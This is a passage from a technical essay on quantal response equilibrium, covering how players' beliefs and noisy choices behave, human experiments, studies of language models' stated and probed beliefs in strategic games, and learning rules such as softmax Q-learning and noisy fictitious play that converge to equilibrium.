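| 1 | 0.89 only | 0.89 | 0.31 only | 0.31 |
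| 2 | 0.60 to 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.12 to 0.40 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.17 to 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.05 to 0.88 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.01 to 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.01 to 0.99 | 0.12 |

The change comes at a λ of about 1.66. Below it the ranges shrink to a point, and above it they don't.

The extremes for Row at λ = 5 are the same two values that the guess-and-repeat method jumped between in this game, because reasoning about a rational opponent involves the same calculation. If Row expects Column to play heads nearly always, Row plays heads. A Column who foresees this plays tails, a Row who foresees Column's tails also plays tails, and a Column who foresees Row's tails goes back to heads. Noisy players respond weakly at each step, so the disagreement shrinks as the reasoning goes on, but with precise players it barely shrinks at each step.

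In this game, then, the three premises determine play when the players are noisy, but no longer do so once the players become precise enough. This is a little surprising, since one might expect common belief in rationality to do more for players who rarely err. At λ = 5, something other than the three premises must explain why the players' expectations are correct.

Players may reach QRE if each knows what the other expects them to do, because Aumann and Brandenburger's two-player argument also applies to players with shocks. Suppose Row expects heads from Column with probability c, Column expects heads from Row with probability r, and neither expectation depends on the player's own shock. Suppose each also knows the other's expectation, payoffs and shock distribution, and knows that the other is rational. Column can then work out how often Row will play heads, and r has to equal that number.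 Row can do the same for c. These are the two equations that define QRE, and the argument works at any λ. Players may also form their beliefs from experience of how the opponent has played, which requires no reasoning about beliefs.

Whatever the source, the expectations have to be very accurate. At λ = 5, Column plays heads 11.7% of the time in equilibrium. If Row expected 15%, Row would play heads 92% of the time instead of 70%.

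### Believing in the other player's mistakes

In regular QRE there are no shocks and the players really do make errors, so a common belief in the first of the three premises would be false. The players must instead believe that the others follow their response functions, which means expecting them to make errors. If they commonly believe that everyone follows the logit rule with λ = 1, the elimination still gives the same numbers as before, because the calculation uses only the response rule.

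Suppose Row and Column both make logit errors, but each expects the other to play the Nash equilibrium. Row expects Column to play heads 10% of the time, which makes heads and tails equally good for Row, so Row plays heads half the time. Column expects Row to play heads half the time, so Column is also indifferent and plays heads half the time. This happens at every λ. By comparison, Column plays heads 10% of the time in the Nash equilibrium and 31% of the time in the QRE at λ = 1.

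Goeree and Louis quote a behavioural economist who said, "I like the Q and the R but not the E." They object that QRE assumes players who make mistakes in choosing can solve, without mistakes, equations that even a perfectly rational player could solve only approximately. They also argue that QRE requires more accurate beliefs than Nash equilibrium does. In their game at the start of this section, an error-free Row plays down whatever Row believes about Column. A logit Row with λ = 1 plays up 24% of the time if Row's belief about Column is correct, but only 12% of the time if Row expects Column to toss a coin.

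People do seem to expect others to make mistakes, at least roughly. In *Noisy Introspection in the “11–20” Game*, Goeree, Louis and Zhang (2016) had 144 students choose among ten boxes in a row. In one version, the amounts in the boxes rose from 11 on the left to 20 on the right. Players received the amount in their box, plus 20 if it was immediately to the left of the other player's. A player who expects the other to take 20 should therefore take 19, a player who expects 19 should take 18, and so on. The experimenters then reversed every amount except the 20, which put 19 at the far left. Reaching 19 by the same reasoning now takes nine steps, but many students still chose it. It pays only 1 less than 20, and it has some chance of winning the bonus if other people's choices are scattered. When the experimenters asked the students what they expected the rest to do, only 14 of 432 answers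 put everyone in the same box.

There is also evidence that people don't carry belief in rationality very far. Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer (2008), in *Heterogeneous Quantal Response Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchies*, ran a betting game with four equally likely states. If both players bet, they receive these amounts, and if either declines, each gets 36 on average:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
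| **First player** | 67 | 7 | 55 | 19 |
| **Second player** | 3 | 63 | 15 | 51 |

The first player learns only whether the state is "A or B" or "C or D". The second learns whether it is "A", "B or C", or "D". A rational second player never bets in A. A first player who realises this won't bet on learning "A or B", because the second player would accept only in B, where the first player gets 7. A second player who anticipates this won't bet on learning "B or C", because of those two states the first player would bet only in C. Second players bet only 5.5% of the time in A, so they got the first step right. They bet about 45% of the time on learning "B or C", but this cost them less than a cent on average, given how first players actually behaved.

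### Models that allow wrong beliefs

Several models keep noisy choice but relax the requirement that expectations be correct. *A Model of Noisy Introspection* (Goeree and Holt, 2004) presents one for games that people play only once. Row makes a logit response, with precision λ₀, to what Row thinks Column will do. Row's idea of what Column will do is itself a logit response, with a lower precision λ₁, to what Row thinks Column expects of Row, and so on. The model assumes that precision falls towards zero in deeper layers because it gets harder to think about what others think you think. Since the deepest layers are random, the starting point of the reasoning doesn't matter, and the model always gives a single prediction. If the precision were the same at every layer and the sequence converged, the result would be a QRE.

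Suppose precision halves at each layer in the game with a prize of 9. Starting from λ₀ = 1, Row plays heads 97% of the time and Column 32%, not far from the QRE's 89% and 31%. Starting from λ₀ = 5, the figures are 30% and 1%, compared with 70% and 12% in the QRE. Noisy introspection gives an answer where the three premises give none, but the answer depends heavily on how fast precision is assumed to fall. Liu and Maccheroni point out that noisy introspection fits only the regular version of QRE. If the noise were payoff shocks with a commonly known distribution, there would be no reason for it to grow with each layer.

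Other models assume that players underestimate each other. In level-k models, level 0 players choose at random, and players at each higher level best-respond to the level just below their own. In the cognitive hierarchy model, players best-respond to a mixture of all the levels below their own, in their true relative proportions. Truncated QRE, which Jia and colleagues fitted to language models, replaces those best responses with logit responses that become more precise at higher levels. Rogers and colleagues proved that truncated QRE converges to the cognitive hierarchy model as the precision of everyone above level 0 goes to infinity. They also showed that truncated and standard QRE are both special cases of a broader model in which players differ in precision and may be wrong about how precise the others are.

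They compared the models on 17 matrix games played by 74 students in California. The table converts each model's likelihood into a share of the possible improvement over random guessing. A model would score 100% if it predicted the actual choice frequencies in every game.

| Model | Same parameters for all games | Separate parameters for each game |
|---|---|---|
| QRE | 50% | 71% |
| Cognitive hierarchy | 33% | 82% |
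| Truncated QRE | 60% | 86% |

Truncated QRE has two parameters and the others have one, so we should expect it to have some advantage. More tellingly, the cognitive hierarchy model does badly when its parameter has to stay the same from game to game. In one game, students chose the equilibrium action 63% of the time. QRE predicted 64%, but the cognitive hierarchy model could predict at most 33%, because no chain of best responses that begins with random play leads to that action. QRE did worse in a version of matching pennies where some actions appeared twice under different labels. It predicted 51% for an action that Row players chose 78% of the time, while the cognitive hierarchy model predicted 73%.

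None of these hierarchies allows players to think that their opponents reason further than they do. Halevy, Hoelzemann and Kneeland (2025) propose an experimental method for detecting players who believe this. The possibility matters for AI agents, since a small model may well have information that its opponent is a larger one.

Goeree and Louis's M equilibrium restricts players' beliefs without describing how they form. Players must be more likely to choose better actions, as in regular QRE. Their beliefs can be wrong, but must rank their own actions in the same order as correct beliefs would. In the game with a prize of 9, Row only has to believe that Column plays heads more than 10% of the time, and Column only has to believe that Row plays heads more than half the time. M equilibrium allows the same rectangle of choices in this game as regular QRE, so an analyst who is satisfied with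 the rectangle doesn't need to assume that beliefs are correct.

Goeree and Louis ran experiments with five versions of an asymmetric matching pennies game. Nash equilibrium, QRE and level-k each predict the same behaviour in all five. But people's choices and stated beliefs differed substantially between versions, and their beliefs didn't match the actual choices in any version.

Goeree and García-Pola (2023), in *S Equilibrium*, found a game in which correct beliefs are plainly the problem. Both players choose red, blue or yellow, and each receives the amount in the row of their own colour and the column of the other's:

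| | Red | Blue | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Red** | 100 | 80 | 10 |
| **Blue** | 100 | 100 | 20 |
| **Yellow** | 80 | 100 | 40 |

In a regular QRE where both players behave alike, blue can't be the most common choice. If it were, yellow would pay more than red, so yellow would have to be more common than red. But whenever yellow is more common than red, it also pays more than blue, so yellow would have to be the most common choice. Yet people chose blue 88% of the time. On average, they expected others to choose blue only 52% of the time and to split the rest almost evenly between red and yellow. Blue is the best choice given those expectations.

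M equilibrium can't accommodate this either, because it allows only the choices that some regular QRE allows. Goeree and García-Pola also say its prediction sets are too large. In their alternative, a player's beliefs only have to imply the same best action as the others' actual choices do, and a parameter controls the size of the prediction sets. In their data, 78% of beliefs met this condition, and sets covering 5% of the possible choice probabilities contained 58% of the observed choices. In every game they report, they rejected the hypothesis that beliefs are fully correct.

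### An agent trained on text about games

How well would the three premises hold if Row and Column were language models trained on game theory textbooks, reports of experiments and a great deal of online argument about both?

The first, that each agent maximises payoff plus shock, barely restricts behaviour in a single game, because an analyst can always find shocks that fit. It restricts behaviour only if the agent weighs payoffs the same way in every game. A model trained on text can instead recognise the game and repeat the published solution, as the small Qwen model in Nie and colleagues' tests probably did with famous games.

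Two models don't have common belief in rationality just because both can recite it from the same textbooks. Like the two players with private notes, neither can be sure what the other has read, or even that the other is a language model. A line in both prompts that describes the players and states that both see it comes closer to a referee's announcement. At λ = 1, the agents don't need infinitely many levels of belief to get close to the QRE, since four steps of elimination put Row within a few percentage points of it. At λ = 5, no number of steps would help, however well the agents reasoned.

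The third premise is probably the hardest to meet, because an agent can't learn the distribution of its opponent's shocks from books. Books describe error-free players and estimate how noisy people's choices are, but an AI opponent's errors depend on its reward training, its instructions and, as GPT-4o-mini's bluffing showed, the wording of its prompt. Row normally can't see any of these. The opponent may also be newer than anything in Row's training text.

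Two copies of one model can each use themselves as a guide to how the other errs. But this breaks another of Liu and Maccheroni's assumptions, that what players expect of others doesn't depend on their own shocks. A copy that leans towards heads can rationally infer that the other probably does too, and that inference leads away from QRE.

A developer could try to supply the missing beliefs by stating in both prompts how often each side plays heads, much as the car buyer knew the salesman's statistics. For two agents with λ = 5, figures of 70% for Row and 12% for Column would work, since agents who believed them would play heads about 73% and 12% of the time. But the developer couldn't use figures taken from other players. If the prompts gave 89% and 31%, which are correct for agents with λ = 1, Row would play heads almost always and Column only 2% of the time, so acting on the figures would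 make both of them false.

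## Do language models hold such beliefs and act on them?

A language model can "expect" something of its opponent in three senses. Its internal state may contain information about what the opponent will do, it may state an expectation when asked, and its choices may imply one. Choices are the hardest to interpret. Suppose Row plays heads 89% of the time in the matching pennies game with a prize of 9. If Row's λ is 1, this implies that Row expects Column to play heads 31% of the time, but if λ is 5, it implies 14%. An observer who doesn't know λ can't tell which of these Row expects.

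A QRE player has a single, correct belief about how the other player will act, and that belief determines the expected payoffs the player responds to. In a language model, the belief it encodes, the belief it states and the belief it acts on can differ. For example, a model might encode that Column plays heads 12% of the time, answer "about half" when asked, and choose as if the figure were zero.

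### What three open models knew about their opponents

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, compared what models encode, what they state and what they do. They tested Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, Alibaba's Qwen3 32B and OpenAI's gpt-oss 20B, all released in 2024 or 2025, on three kinds of game:

- A two-by-two matrix game. The prompt lists the payoffs, which are random numbers between 0 and 10, and a simulated history of up to 30 rounds. The opponent plays each action with a fixed probability that the prompt doesn't reveal.
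- A simplified poker game, in which each of three players holds one card from a deck of 20.
- The Chameleon, a party game. Three of the four players know a secret word, each player gives a one-word clue, and everyone then votes on who doesn't know the word.

A language model represents the text it processes as long lists of numbers called hidden states. A linear probe multiplies each of these numbers by a weight and adds up the results. The researchers chose the weights so that the probe predicted a fact they already knew, such as the opponent's probability of playing A, and then tested the probe on games that weren't used to choose the weights. They applied it at the last point before the model named its action. Separately, they asked the model to state the same fact in words.

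The probes were more accurate than the models' own statements in four of five comparisons. The exception was the secret word in The Chameleon, for which the researchers had to use a cruder readout without trained weights.

One version of the matrix game tests something close to the reasoning that QRE assumes. The opponent was one of two types with different payoffs, and to identify the type, the model had to work out how each would play and compare that with the history of play. Accuracy was sometimes close to chance, but the larger models' accuracy was above 75% when the prompt gave each type's action probabilities. In a related test without those probabilities, Llama chose the best response to the true type 94% of the time. It may have responded directly to the history without identifying the type, so good play doesn't prove that a model has derived its opponent's behaviour from payoffs.

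The researchers also tested whether beliefs changed correctly as evidence came in. Suppose one type of opponent plays A with probability 0.28 and the other with probability 0.63. Each time the opponent plays A, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of the second type by 0.63/0.28, or 2.25, however long the game has lasted. In early rounds the decoded beliefs followed this rule fairly well. By round 10 of the matrix games, the correlation between actual and correct changes had fallen to less than half its initial value, and in the other two games this happened by the third turn. Llama's changes were about the right size at first but later became too small. These later errors may do little harm against an opponent who never changes, because most of what there is to learn can be learned in the early rounds, but they matter more when the opponent is learning too.

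### From belief to action

To test whether the models used this information, Sobotka and colleagues calculated what each would have earned in 1,000 matrix games by always playing the best response to its own decoded belief. This would have raised the payoff in about 95% of games. Llama would have achieved 96.2% of the improvement possible with perfect knowledge of the opponent. Its actual play covered only 34.4% of the distance from random to optimal play. The models would also have earned more by best-responding to their stated beliefs.

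The 95% figure is weaker evidence against QRE than it sounds. A logit player gives the worse action some probability in every game, so it would nearly always earn less than a player who always best-responds to the same correct belief. The 34.4% figure is more informative. In games of this kind, a logit player with correct beliefs would also cover 34.4% of the distance if its λ were about 0.18 per point. Such a player chooses the better action 62% of the time when that action yields 2.7 points more, which is roughly the average difference in these games. Llama's losses alone therefore don't rule out QRE with a low precision.

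The pattern of its errors is harder to reconcile with QRE. When the best response to its decoded belief was the action labelled A, Llama often gave it a probability above 0.9. When the best response was B, the probability was much lower and varied widely. The researchers then swapped the order of the labels, and the extra probability stayed with the letter A instead of moving to the first action listed. (Gemma 4, in Foster's experiments, favoured the first position.)

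This bias does not depend on how much a model loses by choosing wrongly, and it could account for much of the loss. A model that chose A 90% of the time when A was better, and B only 44% of the time when B was better, would also cover 34% of the distance from random to optimal play, even if it ignored the size of the payoff difference. A λ fitted to its winnings would then reflect its preference for the letter A.

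Putting the decoded belief into the prompt reduced the bias and greatly changed the models' choices, but it didn't consistently raise their payoffs. This is discouraging for a developer who hopes to bring agents to QRE by telling each one how often the other plays heads.

### Does the model use what the probe finds?

One objection is that a probe can find information the model never uses. The belief that drives the choice may be spread across the hidden state in a form that a linear probe captures only in part. The researchers' intervention gives this objection some support. They pushed the hidden states in the direction the probe associated with a different opponent strategy, then checked whether the model's choices moved towards those it made when it faced that strategy. In the matrix games, the choices moved that way in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% expected by chance. For gpt-oss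 in the poker game, the result was close to chance.

Sobotka and colleagues reply that their study was meant to measure how far the model uses the information, so they never assumed that it does. Every later component of the network begins by taking weighted sums of the hidden state, much as the probe does, so it can easily use the information. If the model acts on something less accurate, it is failing in one way to turn available information into good actions. They add that the payoff comparison involves no intervention and holds whatever the model computes internally. They also say that stated beliefs, which need no probe, show the same gap.

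The reply successfully defends the claim that the models waste information, but it doesn't settle whether they respond noisily to a correct belief or fairly precisely to a wrong one. Applying QRE requires knowing which, because the two cases would call for different corrections, and the payoffs look the same in both. Another problem is that the belief used in the payoff comparison, the opponent's probability of playing A, could be predicted almost as well by a linear formula applied to the raw history as by the probe. Counting the opponent's past actions gives a good estimate of this probability, so the probe may be reading little more than a record of the history. The evidence that the models compute something of their own is stronger for opponent types and Nash equilibria, where the raw-history formula did no better than chance.

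### Newer models in the same games

The researchers tested three newer models, repeating the parts of the study that don't require hidden states. The gap was much narrower in OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, released in March 2026, which answered without writing out any reasoning. Best-responding to its own stated belief would have raised its payoff in only 8.5% of two-action games, but in 28.1% of three-action games. It still had a letter bias, but towards B.

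GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 could reason before answering, and their letter bias mostly disappeared. Their stated beliefs were also more accurate in nearly every test. Their updating still drifted from Bayes' rule as the game went on, but more slowly. No one outside the companies can probe these models' hidden states, so it is unknown whether they also encode more than they state.

### How deeply models expect others to reason

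In those matrix games, players could count the opponent's past moves. When people play a game only once, they have no history to use, so they must work out what others will do. The standard test is the beauty contest. Everyone chooses a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins. If the others choose at random, their average is about 50 and the best guess is about 33. If the others all work that out and choose 33, the best guess is about 22. The next step gives about 15, and so on towards the Nash equilibrium of 0. Researchers count these steps as levels of reasoning.

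Kader and Lee (2025), in *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, gave this game and two others to six models, 100 times each. Three were standard models (GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5) and three were early reasoning models (OpenAI's o1, Claude 4 Sonnet with thinking and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking). In the beauty contest, the reasoning models reasoned one to two levels deeper on average than the standard models. o1 and Claude 4 Sonnet reasoned most deeply, well beyond typical human subjects, while Gemini 1.5 averaged just under one step, about the same as people. Changing the sampling temperature had little effect.

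A player's measured depth of reasoning depends on its beliefs about opponents as well as its ability. A player who can follow the reasoning all the way to 0 but expects students to average 37 should guess about 24, which looks like level 2. A low guess may therefore mean only that the model expects its opponents to reason well.

Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, separated the two by telling models how deeply their opponents reason. They also avoided famous games, which models may remember from training text, and games in which two depths of reasoning lead to the same action. In one game, five players sit in a ring and each chooses a number from 1 to 20. A player earns a large bonus for choosing exactly 3 less than the left neighbour and a small one for choosing exactly 7 more than the right neighbour. A player who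 doesn't think about the others chooses 20. Players at successive levels above that choose 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16 and 13, so a model can't find the answer by subtracting the same amount each time.

When told their opponents' level, Qwen 3.6 and DeepSeek v4 Pro chose the right number in 86% and 87% of ring games, Gemma 4 in 71% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 41%. Sonnet was almost always within one level. It usually worked out each best response correctly but stopped one step too soon against higher-level opponents. All four models' final choices nearly always matched the expectations in their written reasoning, so the gap between stated belief and action nearly disappeared in these games. This match is weaker evidence than it seems that the models act on their beliefs, because a model can simply continue from the expectation it has just written down. Zhang and Sarkar therefore describe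 their measure as one of consistency, not of what caused the choice.

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, argues that models don't revise such expectations as a game goes on. Teo tested the Qwen 2.5 family, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, in 360 combinations of size, temperature, numerical precision, training and prompt wording. In one game, four players each received 20 tokens in each of ten rounds and chose how many to keep and how many to put in a shared pot. The pot returned 0.4 of a token to every player for each token in it. People start by contributing about half their tokens and then contribute less as the rounds go on, but the contributions of models of every size stayed flat or rose.

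Teo concludes that the models retrieve a fixed level of reasoning that suits the type of game and don't update their beliefs. But each model played with copies of itself. If all four contributed steadily, they were right to expect steady contributions and had nothing to update. Teo's better evidence is that the models didn't cut their contributions in the last round, even when the prompt pointed out that it was the last. Yet contributing a token in that round lowers the player's payoff by 0.6 whatever the others do, so the models must have kept contributing for some reason other than their beliefs about the other players, such as a habit of cooperating. In Kader and Lee's repeated beauty contest, the models saw each round's average and did reason more deeply with this feedback, and the reasoning models learned faster.

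### Do models overrate people?

In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) had five models from 2024 play versions of the beauty contest that experimenters had already run with people, 50 times each, and described the human opponents in the prompt. Four of the five chose lower numbers than people had, the exception being Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model in Meta's 3.1 family. According to HSE University's article about the paper, *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists*, models often lose the game because they expect people to be more logical than they are.

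The winning number is lower than the average guess, so choosing a lower number than the average person isn't a mistake in itself. The table compares the four models' average guesses with the number that would have hit the target exactly, given what people chose. Each group had 18 players.

| Opponents | Target | People's average | Ideal guess | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
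|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, various subjects | 1/2 | 27.1 | 13.1 | 13.4 | 10.3 | 14.7 | 16.9 |
| Students, various subjects | 2/3 | 36.7 | 24.0 | 9.8 | 17.8 | 18.0 | 21.2 |
| Economics students | 2/3 | 29.3 | 19.2 | 13.5 | 22.8 | 22.6 | 23.7 |
| Game theory conference | 2/3 | 19.0 | 12.4 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 4.1 | 5.9 |

All four models guessed too low in the second and fourth rows, which fits the claim that they overrate people. Most of them were close to the ideal guess in the first row, and three of the four guessed too high in the third. So the models did adjust to the opponents described, but these data don't show that they overrate people in general. The models were also told in the prompt that they had the same skills, knowledge and intelligence as their opponents, so they may have been playing the part of students instead of predicting what students do.

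The published version of the study used some newer models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 Maverick. *Scientists reveal the alien logic of AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports that average guesses in the game in the second row ranged from 2.8 to 22.2, so every model still guessed too low. Within the Llama family, larger models guessed closer to 0, which doesn't help against opponents whose guesses average 37.

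With only two players, beliefs about the other player shouldn't matter, because the lower number always wins and so 0 is never worse than any other choice. Against a student, the four models in the table had average choices between 21 and 26. A wrong belief about the student can't explain these choices, because no belief would make them better than 0.

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, similarly found that models including GPT-4o and Llama 3 overestimated people's rationality when their predictions were compared with a large set of human decisions. People make much the same assumption when they interpret each other's behaviour. They also seem to make it about AI, according to *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025), which reports a laboratory experiment in which people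 played beauty contests for £3 prizes. If a person and a model each overestimate the other's rationality, their beliefs aren't those of a QRE, however noisy their choices are.

Direct evidence from play between people and models is limited. *BehaviorBench* (2026) notes that most earlier studies had models play each other, and instead uses records of people playing beauty contest games. *Not Yet* (Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues, 2026) reports that people beat the models in a tournament of Colonel Blotto, a game of dividing troops between battlefields. This result doesn't show whether the models misjudged their opponents or chose badly given what they expected.

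### Opponents who make mistakes

Besides having a belief about how deeply others reason, players in QRE must expect the right amount of error from them. Zhang and Sarkar came closest to testing this. In the second part of their study, they didn't tell models the opponent's level but let them look up 30 of its past actions. The opponent made a logit response to the level below its own, with λ set to 1, 3 or 10 and its payoffs rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

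At λ = 1 and λ = 3, the models chose the right action less often, and their choices no longer matched their stated beliefs. Even at λ = 10, accuracy was between 80% and 91% in one game but below 3% in another.

The scoring makes these figures hard to use, because an answer counted as right only if it was the best response to the opponent's error-free action. In the first of these two games, players choose a number from 50 to 70 and receive that amount, plus 24 if it is exactly 2 below the opponent's number and 8 if it is exactly 1 below. The deepest opponent aims for 52, so the scored answer was 50. In 64 of 80 trials the models chose 70 instead, although they had identified the opponent almost perfectly. Zhang and Sarkar treat this as a failure to act on a correct belief. But at λ = 10 this opponent chooses 52 only 76% of the time, so choosing 50 earns 50 + 0.76 × 24, or about 68.3, on average.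 Choosing 70 earns a certain 70. (The best choice is 68, which earns about 70.2.)

The game with the lowest accuracy has the same problem. Two players each demand between 1 and 20, and both receive their demands if the total is at most 20. Otherwise the player with the lower demand receives 80% of it and the other receives nothing. A level-1 opponent aims for 19, so the answer scored as correct is 18. At λ = 10, the opponent demands 19 only 41% of the time, and the best reply to its actual behaviour is 15. The best reply also differs from the scored answer at every higher level. A model with perfect beliefs about its opponent's errors would therefore have scored close to zero.

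None of this shows that the models allowed for errors. They may have chosen 70 because it is the largest number available. We might be able to tell which explanation is right from their written reasoning. A simple first step would be to score the same choices against the opponent's full distribution.

Some models are good at learning from an opponent's record. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) reports an experiment in which people and several frontier models repeatedly played rock-paper-scissors against opponents with fixed, exploitable strategies. The models won more than the people did because they found the patterns faster. The researchers then used AlphaEvolve, a system that writes and improves programs automatically, to search for short programs that reproduced each player's choices. The programs for the frontier models kept a fuller history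 of the opponent's moves than those for people. To win this way, a model must have a roughly correct expectation of the opponent's next move and act on it. But these opponents followed fixed patterns, whereas a QRE player faces opponents whose chance of making an error depends on how much payoff it would lose them.

### Which of the four premises researchers have tested

| What QRE requires | Most direct evidence | Models tested |
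|---|---|---|
| Correct belief about the opponent's choices | Fairly accurate when there is a history to learn from, but updating weakens as the game goes on | Open models from 2024–25; GPT-5, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for stated beliefs only |
| Choices that follow from that belief | Weak in older models that answer directly; much better in newer ones, especially with written reasoning | The same models, plus DeepSeek v4 Pro, Qwen 3.6 and Gemma 4 |
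| Belief that allows for others' errors | One partial test, with scoring that penalises a correct allowance | Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Qwen 3.6 and Gemma 4 |
| Common belief | None of these studies tests it | None |

The results for the second premise show that such findings quickly become outdated. An analyst relying on the Llama results would expect a gap between belief and action in nearly every game, but GPT-5.4 mini had one in fewer than a tenth of the simplest games. None of these studies includes the models that the leading companies released in autumn 2026.

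The nearest thing to evidence of common belief is Zhang and Sarkar's count of how often a model's reasoning mentioned what the opponent expected the model to do. In the trials with past actions, the rate ranged from 6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 66% for DeepSeek v4 Pro. Such a remark expresses a belief about a belief, which is only one layer above an ordinary expectation and so falls short of common belief. A proper test would give two models accurate figures for each other's choices and vary only whether each is told that the other has the figures too.

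## Reaching the equilibrium by learning instead of reasoning

An agent can play its part in a QRE without any belief about the other player. It only has to keep a running estimate of the payoff from each of its own actions and choose actions with higher estimates more often. When two agents both learn this way, their choice probabilities can converge to a QRE.

### Softmax Q-learning

Q-learning is a standard method of reinforcement learning. In a game with a single decision, the agent stores an estimate Q(j) for each action j and updates it from the payoffs it receives:

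new Q(j) = old Q(j) + η × (payoff from j − old Q(j)).

The learning rate η lies between 0 and 1. At η = 0.1, the estimate moves a tenth of the way towards each new payoff, so older payoffs gradually lose their influence. In the softmax version, the agent chooses action j with probability proportional to exp(Q(j)/T), where T is a temperature.

Suppose the players' estimates have stopped changing, apart from chance fluctuations. Each Q(j) must equal u(j), the expected payoff of action j against what the others actually do, or the updates would still be changing it. Replacing Q(j) with u(j) in the choice rule makes the probability of j proportional to exp(u(j)/T). This is the logit response with λ = 1/T, and since it holds for every player at once, the resting point is a logit QRE. A language model's sampling temperature has no such link to λ. In *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition*,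 Leonardos, Piliouras and Spendlove (2021) prove that in any game, if every player's temperature is above zero, the resting points at which every action has a positive probability are exactly the logit QREs.

The argument assumes that the players' choices are independent. An agent that sees only the payoffs of the actions it takes estimates the payoff of heads from the rounds in which it plays heads. For the two copies of a model that match in 82% of matching pennies games, Column wins equally rarely with heads and with tails. Its two estimates are therefore equal, and it cannot tell from them that it would win far more often by doing the opposite of what the prompt suggests.

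In the matching pennies game with a prize of 9, we only need to track the difference between each player's two estimates. If the players play many rounds between updates, the payoffs they record are close to the expected ones, and each update moves Row's difference a fraction η of the way towards 10c − 1 and Column's towards 1 − 2r. Suppose both players start at 50–50, with T = 0.2 (λ = 5) and η = 0.1. Row's probability of heads rises above 0.99 within five updates, falls to 0.41 by the nineteenth, and climbs back to 0.87 by the twenty-eighth. The swings keep shrinking until it settles at the QRE value of 0.70.

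At this λ, Liu and Maccheroni's three premises ruled out almost nothing, but two agents that don't know they are in a game find the equilibrium because they change their play gradually. With η = 1, their learning rule is essentially the guess-and-repeat method, which jumps between extremes at λ = 5. Near the equilibrium, the swings die out only if η is below about 0.17.

### Fictitious play with noisy responses

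Fictitious play, an older learning rule that George Brown proposed in 1951, does use beliefs, but very simple ones. Each player counts how often the other has chosen each action and best-responds to those frequencies. The frequencies converge to a Nash equilibrium in several classes of games, but a best response is nearly always a single action, so the players keep switching actions even when their beliefs have settled. Drew Fudenberg and David Kreps fixed this in 1993 by adding a new payoff shock to each action in every round.

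Suppose that in the first t rounds Column played heads with frequency c and Row with frequency r. Row now plays heads with probability F(10c − 1), where F is the distribution of the difference between two shocks. The next round changes Row's recorded frequency by

(F(10c − 1) − r) / (t + 1)

on average, and the same holds for Column with F(1 − 2r) − c. The frequencies stop drifting only when r = F(10c − 1) and c = F(1 − 2r), which are the two equations that define structural QRE. At that point each player's belief about the other is correct, but only because it is a record of what the other did.

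Noisy fictitious play requires players to know their own payoffs and observe the opponent's actions, while Q-learning requires neither. But fictitious play leads to structural QRE for a wide range of shock distributions, whereas Q-learning with the softmax rule leads only to the logit version.

### Where convergence is proved

A resting point is of little use if learning never gets there. Hofbauer and Sandholm (2002), in *On the Global Convergence of Stochastic Fictitious Play*, prove convergence of noisy fictitious play for four classes of games. They assume that every player draws new shocks each round, independently of earlier rounds and of the other players, from a fixed distribution that gives every region of possible values some probability and makes choice probabilities change smoothly with payoffs. The results are:

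- Two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss: play converges with probability 1 to the game's only QRE.
- Symmetric two-player games with an evolutionarily stable mixture of all the actions, meaning one that does better against any slightly different mixture than that mixture does against itself: play converges with probability 1 to the only symmetric QRE, if the players come from one population and share one record of past play.
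- Potential games, where all players receive the same payoff, apart from differences that don't affect what they want to do: play approaches the set of QREs if the shock distribution is smooth enough, and settles on a single stable one if a technical condition rules out borderline cases.
- Supermodular games, where a higher action by one player makes higher actions more attractive to the others: play converges with probability 1 if there is only one QRE. If there are several, the theorem guarantees convergence to one of them only in small games.

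The two-player game of shared effort is both a potential game and a supermodular one. At λ = 10, it has QREs in which players choose high effort 2%, about 33% and 99.7% of the time, and the middle one is unstable. If both players' records start above 33%, they rise on average, and if both start below 33%, they fall on average. Learning narrows the prediction more than common belief did, but an analyst who doesn't know the early history still can't tell which equilibrium the players reached.

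The fourth result is weaker because learning doesn't always lead to a QRE. Hofbauer and Sandholm describe a game with five or more players in a ring, each of whom wants to match the next. Almost every starting point leads to a QRE, but with some shock distributions, the average motion from exceptional starting points cycles forever.

Leonardos and colleagues prove that Q-learning converges in networks of competing agents. Each agent plays a separate two-player game with each of its neighbours, must use the same action in all of them, and receives the sum of the payoffs. The theorem requires that the agents' payoffs, each multiplied by a fixed positive weight for that agent, add up to zero whatever the agents do. Every agent must also have a temperature above zero and start with a positive probability on every action. Q-learning then converges exponentially fast to a single QRE, for any number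 of agents and even if their temperatures differ. If some agents' temperatures are zero, play can cycle instead. The convergence proof applies to a continuous-time version of Q-learning, in which agents gather a lot of experience between small changes in behaviour.

Matching pennies with a prize of 9 can be turned into an equivalent zero-sum game. Multiplying Column's payoffs and shocks by 5 doesn't change Column's choices. Subtracting 4.5 from each player's payoff whenever the other plays heads, and 0.5 whenever the other plays tails, doesn't change anyone's incentives, because neither player controls the other's action. After these changes, the two payoffs add up to zero in every cell. Both theorems allow these changes, so both kinds of learning converge in this game at every λ.

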